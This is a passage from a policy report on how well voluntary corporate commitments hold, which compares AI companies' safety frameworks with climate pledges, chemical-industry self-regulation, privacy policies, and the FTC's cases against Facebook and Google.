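| Anthropic: Pentagon limits (2026) | Brief | Yes | Yes, as of spring 2026 |

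Detailed and brief commitments both held in some cases, and companies withdrew one of each. With so few cases, a moderate difference between the two kinds could easily go unnoticed. The comparison is also uneven because the brief commitments mostly limit what customers may do with a product, while the detailed ones limit how the company develops it. A company can turn down one customer and keep selling to the rest, but stopping training eventually hurts every part of its business. If brief commitments hold more often, the reason could be what they limit rather than their length.

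Three companies account for all of these cases, and Anthropic alone for more than half. Its leaders might have made the same choices with a different policy or with none, as their delay of the first Claude suggests. Most of the information about what the companies gave up comes from the companies themselves, which benefit from appearing to have made sacrifices. Amodei was promoting a law when he called the six-week delay substantial, and Anthropic was suing the government when it estimated its losses.

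The most informative decisions are probably missing from the public record. A company that delays a model for safety reasons has good reason to announce it, but if managers decide that an ambiguous test result falls just below a threshold, they release the model on time and outsiders see nothing unusual. In the Opus 4 and Astra cases, companies resolved such doubts against their own commercial interest, but these cases don't show how often companies resolve them the other way.

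## Climate and environmental pledges

Environmental pledges provide a much larger sample than the decisions of three AI companies. Thousands of companies have promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions or joined programs with rules on pollution, and researchers can often check these promises against measured emissions. Like AI safety frameworks, most of these pledges are voluntary, and companies can usually change their own emissions targets.

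### Targets that fell due in 2020

Much of the data comes from CDP, a non-profit that sends large companies a yearly questionnaire about their emissions and targets. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) uses the answers to follow 1,041 companies with targets ending in 2020. It includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%.

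Of these companies, 633 (61%) reported meeting their targets and 88 (8%) reported missing them. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning their targets and never disclosed the results, although they kept answering CDP's other questions. For example, Finnair's financial statements for 2020 didn't mention its target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

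Some of the 320 companies had replaced their targets with more ambitious ones. But Jiang and colleagues could calculate the results for those with targets for total emissions, and 63% of them would have missed. If the same share applied to all 320, about 290 companies in the whole sample missed their targets, and roughly 70% of those never reported it. The pandemic isn't the main reason targets disappeared, because only 15% of them disappeared in 2020.

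As the cost model predicts, companies seldom break a promise openly if they have an easier way out. Differences between countries fit the model too. Where the law required environmental disclosure, 57% of companies met their targets and 34% let them disappear, compared with 71% and 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more scrutiny may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it publicly, and that companies elsewhere may report their successes less accurately, which would partly explain their higher success rate.

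The 88 companies that missed their targets suffered almost no consequences. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and only 26 acknowledged the miss. Journalists reported on just three of the misses, all at companies that had admitted them. On average, a miss had no statistically significant effect on share prices, media sentiment, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Announcing a target, however, had improved media sentiment and environmental ratings.

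Publicity about missed targets may have hurt two companies. Shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did 5.8% and 4.2% worse than expected in the days around news articles about their missed targets, and both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. With only two cases, this could easily be a coincidence. If the effect is real, though, companies are worse off for being honest, since the ones that kept quiet got no coverage.

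Perhaps surprisingly, 61% of companies met their targets even though missing them had few consequences. Some of the targets were probably easy, and the pandemic reduced many companies' activity in the final year. The companies also reported their own progress and already had better environmental records than CDP's other respondents.

Aldy, Bolton and colleagues (2023) report in *Behind Schedule* that 72% of companies were behind the path they had committed to. This is bleaker than the 61% figure but doesn't contradict it, because a company can fall behind and still catch up before the deadline. Aldy and colleagues expect future pledges to include clauses for unforeseen events and to tie executive pay or borrowing costs to results. That would combine an escape clause with a financial penalty, much like the design recommended in work on the trade model.

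### Ambition, type of target and time horizon

In *Managing Carbon Aspirations*, Dahlmann, Branicki and Brammer (2019) tested which features of companies' climate targets are associated with lower emissions. They used CDP data for 2010 to 2013, covering 3,982 yearly observations of 1,335 companies in 42 countries, and measured how much each company's total emissions changed over a year.

Climate pledges can set absolute targets, which limit total emissions, or intensity targets, which limit emissions relative to a measure such as sales. A growing company can meet an intensity target while polluting more. If it cuts emissions per dollar of sales by 20% while its sales grow by 30%, its total emissions rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04).

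| Feature of the target | Difference in yearly change in emissions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Company has an absolute target | 2.2 percentage points lower | 0.035 |
| Company has an intensity target | 0.5 points higher | 0.655 |
| Each extra percentage point of promised cut | 0.05 points lower | 0.031 |
| Each extra year until the target date | 0.11 points lower | 0.089 |

It made no clear difference whether the target covered only the company's own emissions or also its suppliers'. Dahlmann and colleagues also found no overall link between having a target and cutting emissions. That result is weak, because only 5% of the observations came from companies without a target.

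Absolute and intensity targets can be equally exact, so they differ mainly in strictness. The result for ambition also concerns strictness, and it suggests that companies delivered only part of what they promised. The average target ran for about seven and a half years, so a company that promised to cut emissions by an extra 10 percentage points would need to cut about 1.3 points more each year. The estimated additional cut was 0.5 points a year, though errors in the emissions data could account for some of the gap.

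These patterns are not very robust. When the researchers split the sample by companies' emissions relative to sales, compared with industry peers, absolute targets mattered only in the cleaner half. Ambition and time horizon mattered only in the dirtier half, where neither result reached the usual standard of statistical significance. All the factors together explained less than 10% of the variation in emissions.

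Stricter targets don't seem to fail more often. Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether the company missed it. Ioannou, Li and Serafeim (2016), in *The Effect of Target Difficulty on Target Completion*, found that companies with harder carbon targets completed a larger share of them, although this relationship was weaker when companies offered financial rewards for meeting them. One would expect harder targets to fail more often if companies chose them at random, so the likely explanation is that companies set hard targets when they already know how to meet them.

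None of these studies isolates the effect of specificity, because CDP targets normally include a number and a date. Research on executive pay comes closer. Dahlmann and colleagues cite a study of large American companies by Maas, who found that only numerical targets for social performance were associated with better results. Vaguer targets seemed mostly symbolic. But numerical targets can also be too easy. *Difficulty of Sustainability Performance Targets in CEO Bonus Plans* (Lenihan and Brennan, 2023) collected such targets from S&P 500 companies and found that boards had set them below the companies' past performance, so a chief executive could earn the bonus even if performance declined.

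The finding on time horizons shouldn't be applied to pledges for the middle of the century. Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) found that the number of long-term net zero commitments among 1,972 large companies rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. Most of the executives who made these commitments will have retired before the commitments fall due. Dahlmann and colleagues acknowledged that a distant target can be a way of leaving the problem to one's successors.

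### Why good targets may not cause good results

Suppose that in 2014 an electricity company has already decided to close its largest coal plant in 2018. It can safely promise to cut total emissions by 30% by 2020. A rival that plans to expand will prefer an intensity target or a vague aim. By 2020 the company with the strict, exact target will have cut its emissions much more, even if neither target changed any decision. Economists call this selection, and it could produce nearly all the results on target design.

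Dahlmann and colleagues tried to correct for selection by estimating how likely each company was to set a target. This accounts for the choice to set a target, which 95% of the sample had made, but not for the choice between a strict target and an easy one. Their theory is largely about selection, since they treat strict targets as a sign that a company already intends to cut emissions.

Bolton and Kacperczyk (2021), in *Firm Commitments*, found that companies that made commitments went on to reduce their emissions further. The commitments may have caused the cuts, or companies already planning cuts may have been more likely to commit, and the finding fits both explanations equally well. In either case, investors can use strict targets to predict which companies will cut emissions. But if the existing plans explain the cuts, a government that required every company to adopt a strict target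 might see smaller cuts than it expected, because reluctant companies would lack such plans.

### Banks and the end of their alliance

Banks' net zero pledges allow a more careful test, because European regulators keep detailed records of lending. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) examined whether banks changed their lending after they committed to net zero. The banks didn't reduce credit to the industries they had targeted, and they didn't finance more renewable energy. Their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets or cut their emissions. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects.

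Across 19 European countries, Sastry and colleagues found that the largest banks, and those that already lent the most to polluting industries, were the most likely to make climate commitments. Banks also received better environmental ratings after committing. A bank with many polluting clients has the most to gain from looking greener, so making a commitment was weak evidence of its intentions.

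*Walking the Talk?* (2025) reports a more favorable result from surveys of 644 bank chief executives and heads of credit in 33 low- and middle-income countries. Banks that had signed climate initiatives had stronger green practices than other banks, and their borrowers were more likely to make green investments. The European evidence deserves more weight on whether pledges change lending because it comes from loan records rather than managers' descriptions of their own banks. Pledges could still have more effect in countries where green lending is newer.

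Many of the largest banks joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which a UN agency launched in 2021. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). In the United States, Republican politicians accused its members of colluding against the oil and gas industry, and Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citibank and Bank of America had announced their exits by the end of 2024. Sustainable Investor's *Banking on Climate Action* reported that the remaining members voted to loosen the alliance's rules. The alliance still closed in October 2025 after another vote, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). That month a similar group for asset managers stopped asking members to commit to net zero by 2050, according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back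 Membership Goals* (2025).

If the European findings are right, the pledge had required little of the banks, so they left because membership itself had become a political and legal risk. All the departing banks except Wells Fargo seemed to keep their own net zero pledges, according to Trellis' *With the NZBA in limbo, banks risk zombie net zero targets*. Opponents can attack a promise under antitrust law when competitors make it jointly. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could face the same accusation.

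### An outside body that enforces a deadline

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a non-profit, checks whether companies' targets are in line with climate science. A company commits to setting a target and then has 24 months to submit one. Under a policy from January 2023, the SBTi labels a company that misses this deadline "Commitment Removed" on its public website. The company can't avoid the label by editing its own web page, as Anthropic could when it postponed its isolated networks project.

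In 2024, 239 companies had their net zero commitments removed, according to edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*. They included Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart, according to Reccessary's *Hundreds of firms drop SBTi net-zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*. Scope 3 emissions are those of suppliers and customers, which a company can't measure or control very well. Nearly 60% of the 239 had set near-term targets, so many of them gave up only the longer-term promise. In a wider group of 971 companies, 84% had set a target or were waiting for the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) to approve one.

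The deadline made failures visible, but not everyone looked. Pii-Tuulia Nikula, a researcher in New Zealand, told RNZ (2025) that several companies there had publicized joining the SBTi and then left without announcing it. At least one was still promoting a commitment that had expired.

Departures like these can also mislead researchers, because a study of the companies on the SBTi's list today would miss those that left and make the program look more successful than it was. Kaspereit's *A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* avoids this by rebuilding the list from monthly copies of the website going back to 2015.

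### Brief principles, long codes and outside audits

Environmental programs also vary in how much companies have to write down and in who checks compliance. The best-studied is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association created in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Members had to accept ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

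The codes were long but not specific about results. One required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress once a year, and nobody outside had to check the assessment. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

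King and Lenox compared members with non-members at 3,606 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They added up each plant's releases of 246 toxic chemicals, weighted by toxicity, and compared the total with what was normal for a plant of its size and type. Members started out dirtier than average and improved more slowly than non-members. In a stricter analysis that compared each company only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The safest conclusion is that membership didn't speed up pollution cuts.

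Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so without the comparison the program would have looked like a success. Membership may have protected companies from pressure. King and Lenox suggested that a common code can work as a "smoke screen", making careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), dealt more thoroughly with selection. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and relied on factors that made a company more likely to join but shouldn't otherwise have affected its pollution. It estimated that membership raised pollution relative to output by about 15%. In the same researchers' *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, membership appeared to make serious accidents less likely. Accidents cost the American chemical industry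 $3 billion to $5 billion a year, so companies had their own reasons to follow the safety codes, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people.

In 2002 the association decided to require outside certification, which became mandatory in 2005. According to Quality Digest, 87% of the program's requirements went beyond the law in 1988 but only 25% did in 2002, because regulation had caught up, not because anyone had weakened the program. The same requirements can therefore add less constraint as the law gets stricter.

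Certification did not have the effect its supporters had hoped for. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare changes in emissions at member plants with changes at similar non-member plants, and found no clear average effect. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect. Perhaps the auditors had too little to enforce. If a code sets no limit on pollution, an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste, but can't fail it for reducing waste too slowly.

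Results for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, are more encouraging. Its requirements are also mostly procedural, and companies must pass an outside audit to be certified. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining the standard improved their compliance with government regulations. They argue that certification gives a company a reputation it couldn't earn by doing the same things alone. But government inspectors could also punish noncompliance, so the standard may have worked partly by helping companies obey laws they had reason to fear. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Potoski and Prakash also argue that the standard appeals most to companies with middling records, which have room to improve and some desire to do so.

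The UN Global Compact is the closest environmental equivalent of brief AI principles. Companies that join endorse ten short principles on human rights, labor, the environment and corruption. It relies on shared norms and learning, with little monitoring or enforcement. *“Bluewashing” the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2015) compares members with non-members among roughly 3,000 American companies. Members did worse on the more costly aspects of human rights and environmental performance and improved only on superficial ones.

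| Program | Text | Who checked | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Compact | Ten brief principles | Nobody | Very weak | Worse on costly measures |
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Ten principles and over 100 practices | Mainly the company itself | Expulsion possible but not used | No faster reduction in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Long, mostly about procedures | Outside certifier | Unclear | No clear extra effect |
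| ISO 14001 | Long, mostly about procedures | Outside auditor | Loss of certificate | Better compliance with the law |
| Nuclear power industry program | Detailed safety standards | Industry institute, with a regulator behind it | Regulator could shut a plant | Reportedly very successful |

The last row comes from King and Lenox's comparison with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful, though there was no group of non-members to compare its members with.

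Responsible Care's expansion from ten principles to more than 100 practices made no visible difference to pollution while companies assessed themselves, and adding an auditor didn't clearly help either. The two more successful programs had both an outside check and a government able to punish the worst failures, but five programs in different industries can't establish which of these mattered more. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs draw on outside pressure and often use third parties to check compliance. He added that they need a way to change their rules as they grow, so making a commitment very hard to revise has drawbacks.

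### Why AI safety is harder to measure

Climate targets can specify a result because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same harm whichever company emits it, and companies largely agree on how to count emissions. AI risk has no comparable unit, so an AI company can't make a verifiable promise to cut the risk of catastrophe by 24%. Safety frameworks mostly promise tests, safeguards and reports, which makes them more like Responsible Care's codes than like an absolute emissions target.

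King and Lenox could estimate what a typical plant would emit because American law required chemical companies to report their releases. They warned that "in many industries, an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". There are about a dozen AI companies and no common measure of risk, so nobody could repeat their study for safety frameworks.

Some parts of AI safety can be measured, such as the share of jailbreak attempts that succeed. But these measures resemble intensity targets. If a company halves the success rate while the number of attempts triples, successful jailbreaks rise by 50%, and each may be more dangerous if the model has become more capable.

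Nearly meeting a pledge can also achieve much less in AI safety than in climate policy. A company that makes 90% of a planned emissions cut delivers about 90% of the benefit, but an AI company that secures nine of its ten copies of a dangerous model may achieve almost nothing, because a thief could still steal the tenth.

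## Privacy promises and liability for breaking them

American companies can mostly choose what to promise about their customers' personal data, but since the late 1990s the government has punished some for breaking those promises. Like AI safety commitments, privacy policies are largely voluntary, but unlike most of those commitments, they are legally risky to break. If liability makes companies keep their promises, there should be evidence of it in how they handle personal data. Liability might also lead companies to promise less.

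### How a broken promise becomes deception

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, enforces privacy policies under a 1938 law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's decisions.

Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, studied 154 FTC privacy complaints. Eighty-seven clearly relied on deception and 46 on unfairness. To prove unfairness, the FTC has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. Deception is simpler to prove because the agency mainly has to compare what the company told people with what it did.

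Companies settled nearly all the cases, and in most of them paid nothing for the first violation. They agreed to stop, and often to keep records and undergo outside assessments for up to 20 years. The settlement put the company under a legal order in addition to its own promise, and a company that broke the order faced a fine of up to $16,000 per violation at the time of the study.

Customers have had little success enforcing privacy policies themselves. They can't sue under the 1938 law, and courts have rejected most claims for breach of contract, often because the customers couldn't show they had lost anything. In a case against Northwest Airlines, the court reasoned that "broad statements of company policy" don't generally create a contract. Enforcement therefore depends on the FTC, whose privacy division had about 45 staff. The agency had filed only about ten privacy complaints a year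 since 1997, though the number was rising.

### Exact and vague promises in enforcement

Toysmart, an online toy retailer, had promised never to share its customers' information with a third party. When it went bankrupt, it tried to sell that information, and the FTC accepted a settlement that could allow a sale. Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented on the grounds that "'never' really means never". The promise's exact wording made the violation easy for the FTC to identify but didn't guarantee that the agency would insist on full compliance.

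The FTC can enforce vague promises too, but it has to supply the standard they leave out. The drug company Eli Lilly promised to protect the privacy of people who used its Prozac website, then accidentally revealed personal information about 669 of them in an email. The FTC objected to the company's inadequate precautions rather than the accident itself. It pointed out that Eli Lilly had not trained its staff properly, had given the job to an employee with no experience of the program involved, and had not tested the program first.

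As Solove and Hartzog show, many such cases have produced a fairly detailed list of bad security practices, such as storing sensitive data without encryption. Courts similarly made the vague terms of American antitrust law more exact. But companies learn what a standard requires only as cases accumulate, and the FTC is selective about which ones it brings. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, told the researchers that his staff "wouldn't bring a close case". A company that promises "reasonable" security therefore risks liability mainly if its security is plainly bad, whereas one that promises to encrypt every file risks it if it leaves any unencrypted.

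Deception law also limits some of the easier ways to escape a promise. A privacy policy means what a reasonable consumer would understand it to mean, even if the company reads it differently. The FTC also considers settings pages, user manuals, marketing and blog posts, so a company can't rely on an exception buried in the policy. A company can revise its policy for data it collects in the future, but the FTC has treated it as unfair to apply weaker terms to data it already has. AI companies face no general equivalent of this last rule for their safety commitments. When Anthropic made its pause commitment conditional, the new terms applied immediately, including to people who had joined or supported the company because of the old ones.

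Most decisions about what a policy allows never reach a regulator, though. Bradley points out in *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy* that the policy is usually interpreted by people inside the company, when they check whether a plan is consistent with it. The policy then constrains them only if it is clear enough that even a reading favorable to the company requires them to protect consumers' data. This is a good test for AI safety frameworks as well. Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons probably passes, at least in the central cases, but OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard for safeguards doesn't.

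### How liability affects the wording

If exact promises are easier to enforce, a careful lawyer will advise against making them. Solove and Hartzog observed that privacy policies had, if anything, become vaguer over the years as lawyers tried to avoid specific commitments.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an exact promise is worth 10 to a company in customers' trust but carries an expected legal cost of 15, while a vague promise is worth 8 and carries an expected cost of 3. The company would lose 5 by making the exact promise and gain 5 by making the vague one. Without liability, it would choose the exact promise, because it would gain 10 rather than 8. Liability therefore discourages the company from making the exact promise, even though it would make that promise more credible.

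Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, developed a way to score how vague a policy is, so that regulators could find the vaguest ones automatically. They looked for words that leave the trigger for an action unclear ("as needed"), generalize ("usually"), leave open whether the company will act at all ("may"), or leave the amount open ("certain information"). The same kinds of language appear in AI safety frameworks. When xAI weakened its promise to notify law enforcement, it switched to wording that leaves open whether it will act at all.

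Companies also leave out terms. Marotta-Wurgler (2016), in *Understanding Privacy Policies*, examined 261 policies in seven markets and found that the average one complied with 39% of the FTC's 2012 guidelines. Policies were less likely to include terms that would cost the company money or restrict it.

A company that says nothing gives the FTC less to enforce, but it may not lose much trust. Solove and Hartzog cite a survey by Turow and colleagues in which 75% of people wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. If people are reassured just because a policy exists, a company gains little by putting a strict promise in it. An AI company might similarly get much of the credit for having a safety framework even if it requires little.

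None of this research follows the same companies before and after they became liable, so it doesn't show how much of the vagueness is due to liability. Companies also have other reasons to write loosely. They may not know how they will want to use data in two years, and a general phrase saves them from rewriting the policy for every new product. The FTC's willingness to enforce general promises should also somewhat weaken the legal incentive to write vaguely.

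### Longer policies and data collection

The best evidence on whether companies with detailed policies behave better comes from *Privacy policies and consumer data extraction*, a study of more than 5,000 American companies between 2016 and 2023. Ramadorai, Uettwiller and Walther (2025) used language models to read the companies' policies and an automated browser to count the cookies their websites placed on visitors' computers. Cookies are small files that websites can use to recognize and track people.

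Companies that extracted more data had longer privacy policies, which the researchers explain as an attempt to reduce legal risk. In an earlier version of the study, which also used expert legal evaluations, large companies that made moderately intensive use of data had longer and legally more watertight policies but were more likely to share users' data with third parties.

The result shows that length is a poor sign of restraint. It doesn't show that a longer policy makes a company collect more, since a company that does more with people's data has more to disclose. Much of the additional text in a privacy policy gives the company permission to do things by warning customers about them. Safety frameworks have fewer passages of this kind, but an escape clause also gives a company permission.

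Counting cookies can also understate how much data a company gets. Ramadorai and colleagues found signs of a two-tier market, in which companies with middling technical skills collect data and pass it to more sophisticated companies for processing. The sophisticated companies may place fewer cookies and still end up with the data. Judging AI companies only by the models they release would create a similar problem, because much of the risk may come from models they use internally.

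### Certificates and seals

A company can also promise to follow somebody else's rules. In *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, Marotta-Wurgler (2016) found that only 27% of 249 sampled privacy policies claimed to comply with a specific outside guideline. Those policies were generally inconsistent with the guideline's requirements. The guidelines were fairly definite, and the claims were easy to check against the policies, so exact wording alone didn't produce compliance.

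The US-EU Safe Harbor was the most important of these schemes. From 2000, an American company could receive personal data from Europe if it self-certified to the US Department of Commerce that it followed seven privacy principles, such as telling people how it used their data and letting them opt out of some uses. According to the World Privacy Forum's *The US Department of Commerce and International Privacy Activities*, there was no evidence that the department had ever audited the scheme.

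Connolly (2008), in *The US Safe Harbor*, checked all 1,597 entries on the official list against a few of the scheme's main requirements. He found little improvement since two critical reviews for the European Commission earlier in the decade. He also found a growing number of false claims, with some companies saying that the Department of Commerce or the EU had certified them when they had only certified themselves.

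Enforcement came late. According to Galexia (2010), Connolly's consulting firm, the FTC had acted against six organizations by early 2010 for falsely claiming to be members. The agency later accused Google, Facebook and MySpace of violating the principles themselves. Galexia (2013) told the European Parliament that compliance and enforcement had improved somewhat since its first report, but that violations and false claims were still common. The scheme had legal force throughout, because a false claim to follow the principles was deceptive, but companies had little reason to expect enforcement for most of its first decade.

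Private certifiers didn't necessarily do better. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display. Edelman compared its member list with results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for spyware and spam, in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Still, only 5.4% of members failed, according to Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. He disclosed that he was on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

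His explanation is that untrustworthy sites have the most to gain from a seal, and that TRUSTe awarded its seal without checking sites thoroughly. A certifier that earns a fee for each certificate also has a reason not to check carefully. The problem was less serious at BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements. European banks' climate commitments showed a pattern similar to TRUSTe's.

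TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to get the seal and that every successful applicant had to change its policies, practices or website first. Both accounts could be true, because TRUSTe may have improved each site a little and still attracted many that were already worse than average. In addition, its standards were about the use of personal information, and a site can follow its privacy policy while bundling unwanted software with its downloads.

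### Facebook's two settlements

Facebook's early promises were specific enough for the FTC to test one at a time. The table gives five examples from the complaint, published in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*.

| What Facebook told users | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|
| They could limit profile information to "Only Friends" | Apps that their friends used could still get it |
| Apps would get only the information they needed to work | A quiz about a television show could get a user's relationship status and links to all their photos |
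| Facebook didn't share their information with advertisers without consent | Until May 2010, it often gave advertisers the ID numbers of users who clicked on their ads |
| "Verified" apps had passed a detailed review | Facebook charged developers up to $375 for the badge and checked their security no more than other apps' |
| Nobody could see the content of a deleted account | Anyone with the link could still open the photos and videos |

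Facebook's own statements about privacy, some of them emphatic, gave the FTC a standard, so the agency didn't have to decide how much privacy a social network should provide. In an April 2010 blog post, the company denied sharing information with advertisers and wrote, "Any assertion to the contrary is false. Period".

The FTC also challenged a revision that Facebook made in December 2009. Facebook made public some information that users had been able to hide, such as their lists of friends, and overrode the choices they had already made. About 586,000 people had blocked their friends' apps from seeing any of their profile. Facebook told users that the change gave them "more control". The FTC called this deceptive, and said it was unfair to apply the change to information that Facebook had already collected.

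Facebook settled without admitting the charges, and the FTC made the settlement final in August 2012. The settlement carried no fine, according to Orrick's *FTC Finalizes Privacy Settlement with Facebook* (2012). It barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required the company to get users' express consent before sharing information beyond what their settings allowed. Facebook also had to submit to independent assessments every two years for 20 years. Commissioner Thomas Rosch dissented, partly because he worried that the order might not clearly cover every statement made on Facebook, the FTC reported.

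According to the FTC (2019), Facebook was violating the order within months. In May 2012, it had added a notice to its main privacy page that friends' apps could see a user's information. Four months after the order became final, it removed the notice and kept sharing the information. In April 2014, it announced that it would stop letting apps collect data about users' friends, but some apps kept their access until at least June 2018. The FTC also alleged that when apps broke Facebook's rules, the company often considered its own financial interest when deciding whether to act.

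In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. The FTC could seek such a sum because of the 2012 order. Facebook had paid no fine when it first broke its voluntary promises.

The 2012 order evidently failed to stop the conduct, even though it was legally binding and included outside assessments. It may have prevented other violations that nobody knows about. The changes in the 2019 order suggest what the FTC thought had gone wrong. The assessor must now gather its own evidence instead of relying mainly on statements by Facebook's managers, and the FTC can remove the assessor. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must personally certify compliance every quarter, and he could face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. An independent committee of the board oversees privacy,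 which takes some decisions out of his sole control.

The commissioners approved this settlement by a vote of only three to two. The judge who approved it in April 2020 called the alleged violations "stunning" and wrote that they raised doubts about whether the law was adequate, according to MediaPost's *Facebook's $5 Billion Settlement With FTC Over 'Stunning' Privacy Violations Granted Approval*. The penalty came almost seven years after the first order, and Facebook had grown much larger in that time. An AI company could release several generations of models in much less time.

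### Google's promise to end third-party cookies

In January 2020, Google announced a plan to remove third-party cookies from its Chrome browser within two years. A third-party cookie comes from a site other than the one a person is visiting, typically an advertising company's, and the company can use it to track that person across the web. The plan was short and had a deadline, and anyone could check in Chrome whether Google had carried it out.

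Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies from Chrome in June 2021 (to late 2023), in July 2022 (to the second half of 2024) and in April 2024 (to early 2025). In July 2024, it dropped the plan and said it would ask users to choose whether to keep the cookies. In April 2025, it also dropped the plan to ask users.

For most of this period, Google was under legally binding undertakings to the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), but they did not require it to remove the cookies. The CMA was concerned that Google would cut off the tracking that rival advertising businesses depend on while keeping its own (CMA, 2025). The undertakings took effect in February 2022 and required Google to consult other companies about the replacement technology, involve the CMA in its design, avoid favoring its own advertising business, and limit its use of data once the cookies were gone. Google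 had also offered to give the CMA 60 days' notice before it started removing the cookies, according to IAPP's *Google agrees to UK CMA commitments on phasing out cookies* (2021).

The law therefore controlled how Google could keep its promise but left Google free to break it. If anything, the undertakings made the promise harder to keep. The CMA had been concerned that Google's original announcements were themselves likely to be an abuse of its dominant position, partly because they created uncertainty for publishers and advertising companies. A large company may hesitate to announce a bold plan if the announcement alone could lead to an investigation.

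But the undertakings can't fully explain why Google gave up, because it announced the first delay more than seven months before they took effect. Google also had commercial reasons to hesitate, since it earns most of its money from advertising, and the replacement technology didn't work well enough. The CMA's review of tests found that publishers would earn materially less with it than with cookies.

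Dropping the plan also freed Google from the undertakings. Fifteen days after the April 2025 announcement, Google asked the CMA to release it. All fifteen organizations that responded to the CMA's consultation objected, some because Google might change its mind again. The CMA called such changes hypothetical and released Google on October 17, the same day Google announced that it was retiring much of the replacement technology.

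Nobody seems to have punished Google for the broken promise itself. The UK's data protection regulator said it was "disappointed", according to AdExchanger's *The CMA wants updated Privacy Sandbox commitments from Google by next month*. Deception law would have been hard to apply, because a company that honestly describes its plans and later changes them hasn't clearly misled anyone. Google had called the two-year target an intention and made it conditional on finding replacements that worked for users, publishers and advertisers.

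### Deception law and AI safety commitments

In principle, the FTC could treat a false statement in an AI safety framework as deception. Its case would probably be strongest against statements about the present. For example, xAI wrote in its final framework that it had put its security standards in place, which was either true or false at the time. A promise to pause if a model reaches some future threshold is more like Google's cookie plan. A company that revises such a promise before a model reaches the threshold may never have made a false statement.

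The FTC would also have to show that the statement was material to consumers. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care how the company protects its models from theft, though a hospital or a bank might care a good deal. Investors have separate protections under securities law.

If regulators started to enforce frameworks this way, companies would have a reason to replace promises with goals and "will" with "may". Some of this wording is already common, even without much legal pressure. Experience with privacy promises suggests that Anthropic's lawyers, for example, would insist more on the phrase "public goals" if the company could be fined for missing a commitment. Liability for false statements is therefore likely to work better alongside a legal duty to publish certain specific commitments, as some recent AI laws require, because a company then can't avoid liability by leaving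 them out.

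## Legal duties and outside review

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that require the largest AI companies to have a safety framework, so these companies can no longer choose to promise nothing. Outside researchers have also begun checking some companies' safety claims from the inside. Under the cost model, a law or a reviewer matters if it makes it harder for a company to defend a convenient reading of its framework or to adopt a new text.

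### Three laws

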